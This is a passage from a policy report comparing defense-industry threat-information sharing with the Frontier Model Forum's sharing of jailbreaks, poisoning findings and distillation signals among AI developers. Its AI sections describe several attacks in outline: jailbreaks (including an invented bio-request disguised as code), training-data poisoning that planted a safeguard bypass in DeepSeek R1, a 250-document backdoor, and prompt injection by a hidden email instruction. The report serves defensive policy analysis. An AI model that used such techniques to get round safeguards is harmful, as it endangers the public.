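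It is less certain how useful this information has been. The official who praised the growth of trust admitted that the Pentagon's information was "not always terribly useful" because the same attackers used slightly different tactics against contractors. The participants in the 2009 conference wanted classified information to be timelier and more relevant. Some of the signatures in the government's 2011 pilot were already out of date when companies received them. A government reply may therefore add little for a large prime contractor with its own analysts, but it could greatly help a small manufacturer that has never examined malicious software.

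The case for warning companies outside ND-ISAC is stronger. ND-ISAC had a little over 100 members in 2019, while the defense industry has many thousands of companies. If B's report stays inside ND-ISAC, a nonmember supplier may lose the same drawings a week later. DCISE can warn participants in its own program, and the Pentagon may alert other organizations whose work the attack could affect.

A company has too little reason to take those outsiders into account. Suppose the staff time and legal risk of a voluntary report are a burden of 5 to B, and the government's analysis is worth 3 to B. The report is worth 1 to each of 50 other companies. B would lose 2 by sending the report, so it doesn't, even though everyone together would have gained 48. If stronger confidentiality reduced B's burden to 2, B would gain 1 and send the report.

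DCISE makes reporting an intrusion less risky for a company by hiding its name from competitors, but it cannot hide the name from the Pentagon. That may be why the Pentagon does not rely on voluntary reports for intrusions that threaten its own information.

Companies can tell the government only part of what they know. The server's address and the program's fingerprint are useful to thousands of companies and reveal little about B, so B has few good reasons to withhold them from DCISE. An account of the alarm that B's staff ignored is more embarrassing and would mainly help other security teams avoid the same mistake. B could reasonably share that account only with people it trusts.

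### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress tried to reduce these legal risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. People often call it CISA 2015, but it is separate from the federal agency with the same initials.

The Act allows a company to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with any other company or with the federal government, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. The company must be acting for a cybersecurity purpose, and it must still protect classified information. It does not have to belong to ISAC. U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* sets several conditions:

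- Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat.
- Companies that send or receive indicators must protect them from unauthorized access.
- A recipient must obey any lawful restriction that the source placed on how it may use or share them.

The last condition may matter for ND-ISAC's color labels, which are not legally binding by themselves. If A sends B an indicator under the Act and marks it Amber, A could argue that the law requires B to respect the label. That argument would be weaker for material that is not an indicator or a defensive measure, such as A's opinion of a vendor.

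Competitors that exchange information also risk being accused of collusion, which violates antitrust law. The Act exempts companies from that law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cyber threat. This would cover both A's post and a phone call in which A's analyst helped B find the malicious program. The exemption does not cover price-fixing or exchanges about prices and future competitive plans. ND-ISAC's remote-access group wanted members to present a common position to vendors. Asking together for a security fix would probably be safe, but bargaining together over the price would not.

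The Act also protects companies from some lawsuits. The U.S. Code section *Protection from liability* requires courts to promptly dismiss a case against a private company for monitoring its systems, or for sharing or receiving indicators, as the Act allows. A customer could not successfully sue B just for telling A about the second server, but it could still sue B for failing to protect its drawings, since the Act does not excuse poor security.

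State and local governments may not release the indicators companies share with them under public records laws, or use them to regulate a company's lawful activities. They may use them to inform new cybersecurity rules. The Act has similar provisions for federal agencies. It therefore protects a server's address fairly well from public records requests, but not a candid account of how a company's defenses failed.

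### The Act's lapses and the December deadline

The Act ran for ten years and expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods through government funding bills. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

The most recent vote to extend the Act was on September 1, 2026, when the House easily passed a temporary spending bill (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). That bill moved the Act's expiry to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

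Members of both parties support a longer renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is the main obstacle. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to add a provision barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about the agency CISA, and the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the agency with the Act.

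Supporters of renewal have turned to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version would renew the Act for ten years but the Senate version would not. On November 1, 35 business groups asked the leaders of the two armed services committees to put the renewal in the final bill. They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share information faster too. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also want a renewal without extra conditions.

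When the Act lapses, companies can still share information about attacks, but they lose its special protections and have to rely on ordinary law. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell an analyst to wait before sharing. Peters proposed a bill that would have retroactively protected companies for what they shared during the first lapse.

The practical effect seems small so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is one person's impression, and his members are security companies whose products depend on sharing. But it fits the interviews in which Sedenberg and Dempsey found no evidence that the Act had increased sharing.

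DSIE's members also shared information for several years before the Act existed, relying on their own agreement and on people they knew, so an established exchange like ND-ISAC could probably survive another lapse. A lapse would be harder on a small supplier still deciding whether to join, or on companies in another industry trying to set up their first exchange.

### The end of CIPAC and its replacement

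Contractors also need a way to meet confidentially with officials, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public. In a notice, the Department of Homeland Security (2006) cited its advisers' warning that disclosing such discussions would help the country's enemies choose how to attack critical infrastructure.

The department therefore created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework that let industry and government councils meet in private. DSIE was on the agenda when officials and defense companies met under CIPAC in February 2008. The 2009 proposals to connect DSIE with DCISE would also have used CIPAC's councils.

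The Trump administration abruptly ended CIPAC in March 2025. Representatives of several industries told Smart Cities Dive that their sectors had then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government. The publication did not report whether defense was one of those sectors. Defense contractors could still warn one another through ND-ISAC, because private companies that exchange threat reports among themselves are not a government advisory committee. The end of CIPAC mainly affected discussions between industry and government, such as those between the defense industry's coordinating council and the Pentagon.

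At the end of June 2026, the Department of Homeland Security announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It keeps the paired industry and government councils and adds others for regions and for problems that affect several sectors. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that the department exempted ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because it deals with sensitive subjects.

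ANCHOR-CI restores private meetings but, according to Smart Cities Dive, lacks the liability protections that CIPAC had. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said companies had counted on those protections when they spoke openly about their vulnerabilities. The 2015 Act might fill part of the gap while it is in force, but a discussion of how an industry would cope with a major attack goes well beyond the indicators and defensive measures the Act covers.

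Under the new framework, CISA also approves the members that councils propose and can appoint others. The defense industry's council has its own admission rules, including a ban on companies controlled by a foreign power. It is not yet clear what would happen if CISA wanted to appoint a company that the council would have rejected. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years, and the department can renew it for further two-year terms.

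## Threat sharing among AI developers since 2025

AI developers involved their lawyers in threat sharing from the start. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 and asked it to create secure ways to exchange information about AI risks. The Forum started with material that members had already published. It alerted researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse) and when OpenAI published threat intelligence reports.

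Meanwhile, experts and lawyers from the Frontier Model Forum's member firms spent about a year working out what else the firms could tell one another. On March 28, 2025, the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement. The defense contractors had worked in the opposite order, talking informally for about two years before they created DSIE.

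### What the agreement covers

The agreement has three categories. The examples below are invented.

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws.** These are ways of getting around a model's safeguards or corrupting the model itself. Suppose a tester finds that a model will explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium if the request looks like a piece of computer code. Other developers can try the same trick on their own models and train them to refuse. The category also includes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change how it behaves.
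- **Threats.** These are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. If hackers send malicious emails to a developer's engineers in order to steal a model, the developer can share the senders' addresses and methods. ND-ISAC's members share much the same kind of information.
- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human direction. A developer might discover in testing that its new model can break into a well-defended network by itself.

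Reports of dangerous capabilities have no close equivalent among defense contractors, because the developer is describing its own product rather than warning its peers about an attacker. If it reports a capability before releasing the model, competitors learn how good the model is and perhaps that a release is near. The Forum has not said publicly whether members report such findings before release.

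The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow to bring together the teams that work on the most serious risks and give them information they could use. The agreement would not cover, for example, a chatbot that gets historical dates wrong.

### How members handle the information

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the rules. It lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and planning how to respond to incidents. Every use must serve safety or security.

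For example, a company that receives a rival's jailbreak would be allowed to generate thousands of variations and train its own model to refuse them, but not to use a rival's collection of difficult biology questions to build a better product for drug companies. Other members would have trouble noticing a violation because developers train their models in private. The Forum does not describe any audits or penalties.

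The Forum says that its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it gives few details of how they work. In its public accounts, it does not mention labels like those of the Traffic Light Protocol or say whether staff check reports before other members receive them.

It is also unclear whether the Forum tells members which company supplied a report, hides the source or lets each company choose. Hiding the source would give limited protection, because a member receiving a report has only five other companies to consider. If the report described a jailbreak written for one company's model, members could probably identify that company at once. Naming the source should also be less risky than in a large exchange, since six companies make only 15 pairs.

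So far, the agreement covers sharing among companies. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what members might share with governments through it. The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports because, as defense contractors would recognize, companies would tell their peers less about a problem if doing so could create a duty to report it to a regulator.

### What the first year produced

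On February 16, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures.

The Forum also used the agreement to develop materials on dual-use prompts, questions that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A question about how a toxin affects nerve cells, for example, might come from a medical student or from someone planning a poisoning. The materials include guidance on how models should answer such questions and sets of questions for testing the models. Some of what the Forum hopes to distribute in future is too sensitive to publish because it could help the people it is meant to stop.

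The update contains no numbers, so it does not show how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them or how many of the six companies contributed. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms," but it did not describe any.

Like ND-ISAC's statements about itself, this makes a benefit plausible but doesn't show how large it is. The Forum could provide better evidence fairly easily. When one developer shares a jailbreak, the others can test it on their own models before and after they make changes. If it worked on four of the other five models in January and none in March, the Forum could publish that result without revealing the jailbreak or naming the companies.

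### Who belongs and who does not

The agreement binds Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director named the same six members in testimony to Congress in June (Meserole, 2026). According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale to join, and the Forum also looks for a proven commitment to safety.

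The most prominent American developer outside the group is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that the group also has no startups or smaller companies. No Chinese developer is on the list of members, and neither are Nvidia and the startup Reflection, which both offer models that anyone can download.

Six companies are few enough for their researchers to get to know one another, as DSIE's early members did. But a jailbreak that works on a member's model may also work on a nonmember's, and the nonmember will not hear about it through the Forum. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and three months later it was still working on this.

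### Sharing information about distillation

Distillation means prompting one AI model to produce answers that can be used to train another, as Toner (2026) explained to a Senate committee. Developers often do this with their own models, for instance to make a smaller and cheaper version. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission. They collect a very large number of answers, sometimes through accounts that hide their identity, and train their own model to answer the same way. This gives them some of the competitor's model's abilities without the cost of developing them.

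OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed such campaigns in early 2026. That April, the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that violated their terms of service, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

The three companies have clear reasons to combine what they know. Suppose each company investigates any group of linked accounts that sends more than 100,000 prompts a day. A Chinese developer that wants 240,000 answers a day could get 80,000 from each company without triggering an investigation. If the companies compared records and saw that the accounts used the same network addresses, they could recognize a single campaign more than twice the threshold. Sharing would also help when one company closes the accounts and the same people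 move to another.

Neither the companies nor the Forum has published a list of what they exchange. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested several things that would be useful:

- details that identify suspicious accounts
- the networks they connect from
- patterns in how they behave
- "hashed" prompts

A hash acts as a fingerprint of a prompt's text, so two companies that compute the same hash have received the same prompt. They can learn this without showing each other what their customers wrote. As with files, though, a tiny change to the text produces a different hash. Attackers would find it harder to disguise patterns of behavior, such as thousands of accounts working through the same subjects in the same order.

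There is no public evidence of how much distillation the sharing has prevented, but the problem is clearly not solved. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Meserole testified that foreign developers used to be 12 to 18 months behind American ones, and that distillation had helped narrow the gap to four to six months. Nobody knows what the gap would have been without the sharing.

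### Why antitrust law makes the firms cautious

In testimony that Just Security quotes, Meserole said that the Forum's members had to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which describes information sharing to detect distillation but no joint action to stop it.

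Under American antitrust law, competitors run a greater legal risk when they act jointly than when they exchange facts. If OpenAI tells Google that certain accounts look like part of a distillation campaign, Google can check its own records and decide for itself what to do. If the two companies agree not to serve a particular customer, they may be organizing a boycott. An agreement to give only trusted partners access to new models for the first few months would be riskier still. It might well slow distillation, but courts could see it as an agreement to restrict supply, which they may treat as illegal whatever its benefits.

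According to Just Security, several things make it harder for a company's lawyers to approve such contacts. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but an answer often takes months. The 2015 Act that protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators was not written for distillation, though it might cover some of the same technical data. Lawfare published a similar argument that the perception of legal risk alone can keep cautious companies from working together on safety.

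The Just Security article is detailed, but it was written by people who had proposed new legislation and advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject. The article also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. The law did not stop the same six companies from sharing jailbreaks. Distillation is probably harder for them to discuss because the obvious response is to refuse customers or restrict a product.

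The companies may also have a reason to emphasize the legal obstacle. They have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down AI development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request, suspecting that large developers want to protect their position from smaller rivals. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also questioned the companies' sincerity. But an exemption for warning one another about attacks would be much narrower, and the administration itself promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against distillation.

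Private lawsuits are also a risk. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over an alleged agreement to slow their development of AI, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The case is not about threat sharing, but it illustrates why reassurance from federal agencies might not satisfy a company's lawyers, since private individuals could still sue.

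On July 23, 2026, a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let companies exchange information about certain AI security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's release to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department.

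Even with this protection, a company that was sued could face an expensive court case, because it would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes.

It is unclear whether the bill would let two developers agree to refuse the same suspicious customer. The part that protects information sharing does not permit boycotts, but the part on limiting the release or use of AI might cover such an agreement.

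### The government's proposed AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create and run a separate exchange, an AI-ISAC, to promote the sharing of information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The planned AI-ISAC was meant to help companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. If a hospital discovered that an attacker could trick its AI scheduling system by hiding an instruction in an email, a bank or power company with similar software would want to know, but none of the three qualifies for the Frontier Model Forum. Existing ISACs could pass on the warning, but each mainly serves its own industry. The AI-ISAC would have been the first to cover a technology instead of a sector.

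In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said there was no timetable for the center. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo on how to set it up was circulating among the agencies involved. Officials did not want to duplicate what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). They also worried that if they designed the center badly, the industry would set up a parallel group. In a sense, the industry had already done so through the Forum's agreement, which was almost a year old.

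The government then turned to other bodies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber director to organize cooperation between AI developers and providers of essential services. The White House announced the resulting group in July. Its members are supposed to share the software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find, to coordinate their responses and avoid duplicate work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Developers of open-source models take part, but the cyber director did not name them.

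This group does part of what officials had planned for the AI-ISAC, but Homeland Security was not among the agencies that Trump told to set it up. In October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, part of Homeland Security, had no visible role in the task force. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussions of it, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller that the task force might have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

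On November 12 the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened. The government may have dropped or postponed the idea, and no official seems to have said which.

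### The December 2026 findings on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when.

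Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two other attacks its researchers had found with Claude. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publication gave attackers little they could exploit. The later findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

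These weaknesses are also much harder to deal with than a malicious server, whose address a contractor can block. They are in the underlying mathematics, so organizations have to replace the algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their replacement to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Anyone who learns the attack method before then might be able to use it against systems that still have the old algorithms.

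The companies could withhold the method because defenders do not need it. The remedy is to adopt the government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA urged this on December 2, three days before the companies' statement.

Secrecy probably helps for only a limited time. If two companies separately found such weaknesses within a few months, a third could too, and the statement notes that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. Withholding details also prevents organizations from judging for themselves which of their systems are most exposed. Conflicting warnings had unsettled markets in the week before the announcement, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

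The companies do not say when they learned of each other's findings or whether they told other developers. The discoveries seem to fit the Forum's category of capabilities of concern, which includes offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening their safeguards so that their models do not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Other developers have reason to want at least a general warning, because they may release a model that provides such help if they do not know what to look for.

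## Which of the defense rules suit AI developers

Large defense contractors shared information in a small circle of competitors, under a confidentiality agreement, and usually told each other which company had supplied each report. The argument that AI developers should copy them needs five premises:

1. A few companies face the same attackers, who reuse their methods.
2. Information about attacks reveals little of what the companies compete on.
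3. Members can recognize who contributes and exclude those who only take.
4. The law allows the companies to share.
5. A common customer gives them all a reason to invest in security.

The premises behind the defense rules were roughly true of the prime contractors in DSIE's early years. For AI developers, most of these premises hold for some kinds of information but not others, and the premise about a common customer is mostly false.

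### Attackers in common

Several developers have accused Chinese firms of taking material from AI models, and at least two have accused the same firm, DeepSeek. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that it had taken material from ChatGPT. Independent experts later alleged that it had also distilled Google's Gemini. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, collects these accusations. They remain allegations, some from companies that compete with DeepSeek.

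Data poisoning is a better reason for AI developers to share threat information. An attacker who plants malicious text in public computer code does not have to choose a victim, because every developer that collects the code may train a model on it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator poisoned DeepSeek's R1 this way, so that users could get around its safeguards. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker can trigger later. The number was the same for models of very different sizes, though the largest was small by today's standards.

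A developer would struggle to find 250 poisoned documents in an enormous collection, but if another developer had already found and shared them, the first could search for those documents the same day. Knowing a malicious internet address helps a second company only if the attacker uses it again, whereas a poisoned document may already be in every developer's training data. A model that has already learned the bad behavior from the documents would still need repair.

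AI weakens the case for sharing indicators. Hutchins and colleagues expected intruders to reuse tools and servers because replacing them was expensive. An attacker with capable AI agents can write new malicious software for each victim at little cost, so defenders may catch fewer attacks with a list of old addresses and file fingerprints than they did in 2009.

But attackers can't change everything so easily. They still need a way in, and companies tend to have the same weak points. Earlier in 2026, outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a supplier's systems, according to a developer quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of Salesforce's business software. In October, a different group entered Anthropic's own business systems through other companies' software. Both cases involved the same victim, so they are weak evidence about the industry, but they suggest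 that developers should exchange accounts of how intruders get in, not just lists of addresses.

### What a report gives away

A contractor can report a malicious address without revealing anything about the aircraft it is designing. An AI developer can also report one without revealing anything about its model, but reports that deal more directly with the model reveal more.

Training methods are the hardest case. A fighter's design fills thousands of drawings, so a rival that hears about a theft still does not have the design. But a good idea about training might fit into one sentence, so a developer that told its peers which research notes an intruder had copied, and why they mattered, might give away the idea.

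Jailbreaks are riskier to share than malicious addresses. An address is useful mainly to defenders, but anyone who receives a jailbreak can use it to attack the model of the company that shared it. Jailbreaks also take longer to fix. A company can block an address in minutes, but teaching a model to refuse a new jailbreak takes training and testing, and a crude fix would make the model refuse legitimate questions too. A developer may therefore want to fix its own model before telling anyone, which leaves other developers exposed in the meantime.

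Attempts to steal model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are easier to report. A warning can list the accounts the intruders tried and the software they exploited without revealing how the developer trained the model. Such warnings are most valuable before a theft succeeds, because the weights amount to the finished product. A thief needs only suitable computers to use them, whereas someone who steals a fighter's drawings still has to build a factory.

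The Frontier Model Forum's members already share jailbreaks, under rules that limit their use to safety and security, so they consider the risk acceptable for at least some jailbreaks. They may still be unwilling to share their most effective jailbreaks or anything about an unreleased model. The sensible rule is to share information about network attacks widely, share jailbreaks only with the people who repair models, and not share training methods.

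### Members who only take

With six members, it is easy to notice when one isn't sharing, if reports are signed or the Forum's staff count each member's reports. But a small group offers each member less. In the earlier model, each of 12 companies had a net gain of 6 per round. With six companies, each would gain 5 from the others' posts and lose 5 by posting its own, so none would have a reason to share.

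Each report must therefore be worth more. If a report is worth 2 to each recipient instead of 1, a member gains 5 per round. When companies value the next round at 90 percent of this one, sharing can last if the group catches a silent member at least 11 percent of the time. A jailbreak that works on several models could well be worth that much. AI developers are less certain to be patient than defense contractors, since a developer that hopes for a decisive lead within two years might care little about later rounds. If it valued the next round at half of this one, the group would have to catch a silent member every time.

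AI developers can judge contributions more easily than contractors can, because a developer can try a jailbreak on its own model and see within minutes whether it works. It can tell if another developer has sent a hundred worthless jailbreaks, and it has less need to know who sent one that works. The main argument for named sharing is therefore weaker for jailbreaks than for network indicators.

Excluding a member could also harm the public. If the group expelled a developer for contributing nothing, its model would remain open to tricks that the others had blocked, and someone seeking help with a biological weapon could use it. The group could instead use something like the milder penalties that Naghizadeh and Liu studied. A poor contributor might lose access to test collections and detailed discussions but still receive urgent warnings. This would make free riding somewhat more attractive,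 but that seems better than leaving a dangerous flaw unfixed.

### What the law allows

Contractors exchanged information for years under ordinary law, and the Forum's agreement shows that its members' lawyers also accept some sharing. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said jointly that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to violate antitrust law. According to FDD, they made an exception for information that might reveal relevant business details or affect prices.

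Evidence about distillation comes close to that exception. To recognize a campaign, companies may need to compare large amounts of user data, which could also show a rival how much customers use a service. They could reduce the risk by sharing network addresses and patterns of behavior but not what any customer paid.

The 2015 Act's definition of a cyber threat indicator includes software weaknesses, but it is unclear whether a court would apply it to a jailbreak, which can be just a cleverly worded request in plain English. FDD recommends that Congress amend the Act to cover AI companies explicitly and that the two agencies issue a new opinion on distillation. Until then, the law much more clearly supports sharing network indicators than sharing information about models.

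### No customer like the Pentagon

No customer has the kind of power over AI developers that the Pentagon has over defense contractors. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, while the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. These figures are old and cover all sorts of suppliers, and the dollar amounts are what the contracts might be worth rather than what the Pentagon paid.

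Defense contractors also hold parts of one another's designs, so each has a selfish reason to care whether the others' networks are secure. That reason is weaker for AI developers, who mostly do not hold one another's weights, although stolen weights could still give all of them a new competitor.

Developers' safety commitments differ widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies in which 12 AI companies explain how they would manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent, and a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54 percent. The scores measure written commitments rather than actual security. Those commitments would probably be more alike if the companies all had the same demanding customer.

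Sharing threat information may not require a common customer, however. Banks have no single dominant buyer, yet thousands of financial firms belong to FS-ISAC. AI developers have no such buyer either, so they have one less reason to stay silent, because admitting a weakness to an official does not put most of their income at risk. But nobody enforces a minimum standard of security among them. An exchange could partly make up for this by admitting only companies with staff who can protect confidential reports and act on them.

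### The intrusion at Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, a months-old security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a program that lets outside researchers look for flaws in Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents entered through third-party software for tasks such as sales and administration. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and workplace messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

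Anthropic said that the agents had reached only a limited set of systems, and no model weights, source code or customer conversations. It told the Washington Post that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off access the same day. The company had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

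*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that the systems held some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had repaired it. Other companies used the same software.

A warning could therefore have helped Anthropic's competitors. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called the risk of connecting outside applications a huge problem for everyone. There is no public account of whether Anthropic warned other developers. The following table is a judgment about what would have been worth sharing.

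| Information | What a peer could do with it within a day | Why Anthropic might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| The products and their flaws | Disable the products until the suppliers repaired them | A leak before the repair would help real attackers |
| What the products had permission to reach | Remove similar permissions on its own network | It shows how Anthropic arranges its systems |
| Traces of the agents' activity | Search its own records for the same pattern | It may show what Anthropic's monitoring missed |
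| Messages and meeting transcripts | Nothing useful for defense | They may reveal unreleased models and plans |
| Salaries and job offers | Nothing useful for defense | They are private, and rivals could use them to set pay |
| Customers' and partners' contact details | Nothing useful for defense | They are private and commercially valuable |

The most useful information and the most sensitive information hardly overlap. Anthropic could have named the products and left out everything the agents read. Cathedral's internet addresses would have been much less useful than the product names, because blocking an authorized tester does not stop a hostile group from using the same flaw.

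Named sharing would have let another developer's analyst phone Anthropic to ask which permissions had caused the problem. It would also have helped recipients judge the warning, since Anthropic and Cathedral disagreed about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral had disclosed everything it did. But the instruction to disable a product would have worked almost as well anonymously, and Anthropic might have preferred to send it that way before the story became public.

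A non-disclosure agreement would have made it safer to describe the flaws before the suppliers repaired them. It would not have kept the intrusion out of the news, because the Washington Post obtained a draft of Cathedral's report, and the agreement would not have bound Cathedral, a non-member. Sharing salaries would still have been unwise, since competitors that exchange such figures may violate antitrust law.

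An inner group would have helped Anthropic share what its monitoring missed. Anthropic might describe that gap to five security chiefs its own chief knows, but not to a hundred companies. The exchange's staff could then send everyone else a short warning that named only the products. Cognition, which is outside the Forum, might have received that warning. The Forum's six members are few enough for the detailed discussion, so they would need a separate inner group only if many more companies joined.

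### The engineer at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology.

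Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the allegations against an OpenAI engineer. On about September 30, the company's staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and they concluded that somebody had installed it two days earlier. On October 5, security staff opened a bag in another room and found a similar device with the engineer's wallet. Prosecutors also say he had used a workplace tool to look up buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

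Other developers could have acted on a description of the suspect's method without knowing his name. On October 1, they could have checked behind the televisions in their own conference rooms and looked for employees who searched for meetings they had no reason to attend. The case did not become public until the Justice Department announced it on October 13. OpenAI might still have had good reason to wait. A warning to several companies could have reached the suspect through a friend, and investigators may have wanted him to act normally while they watched.

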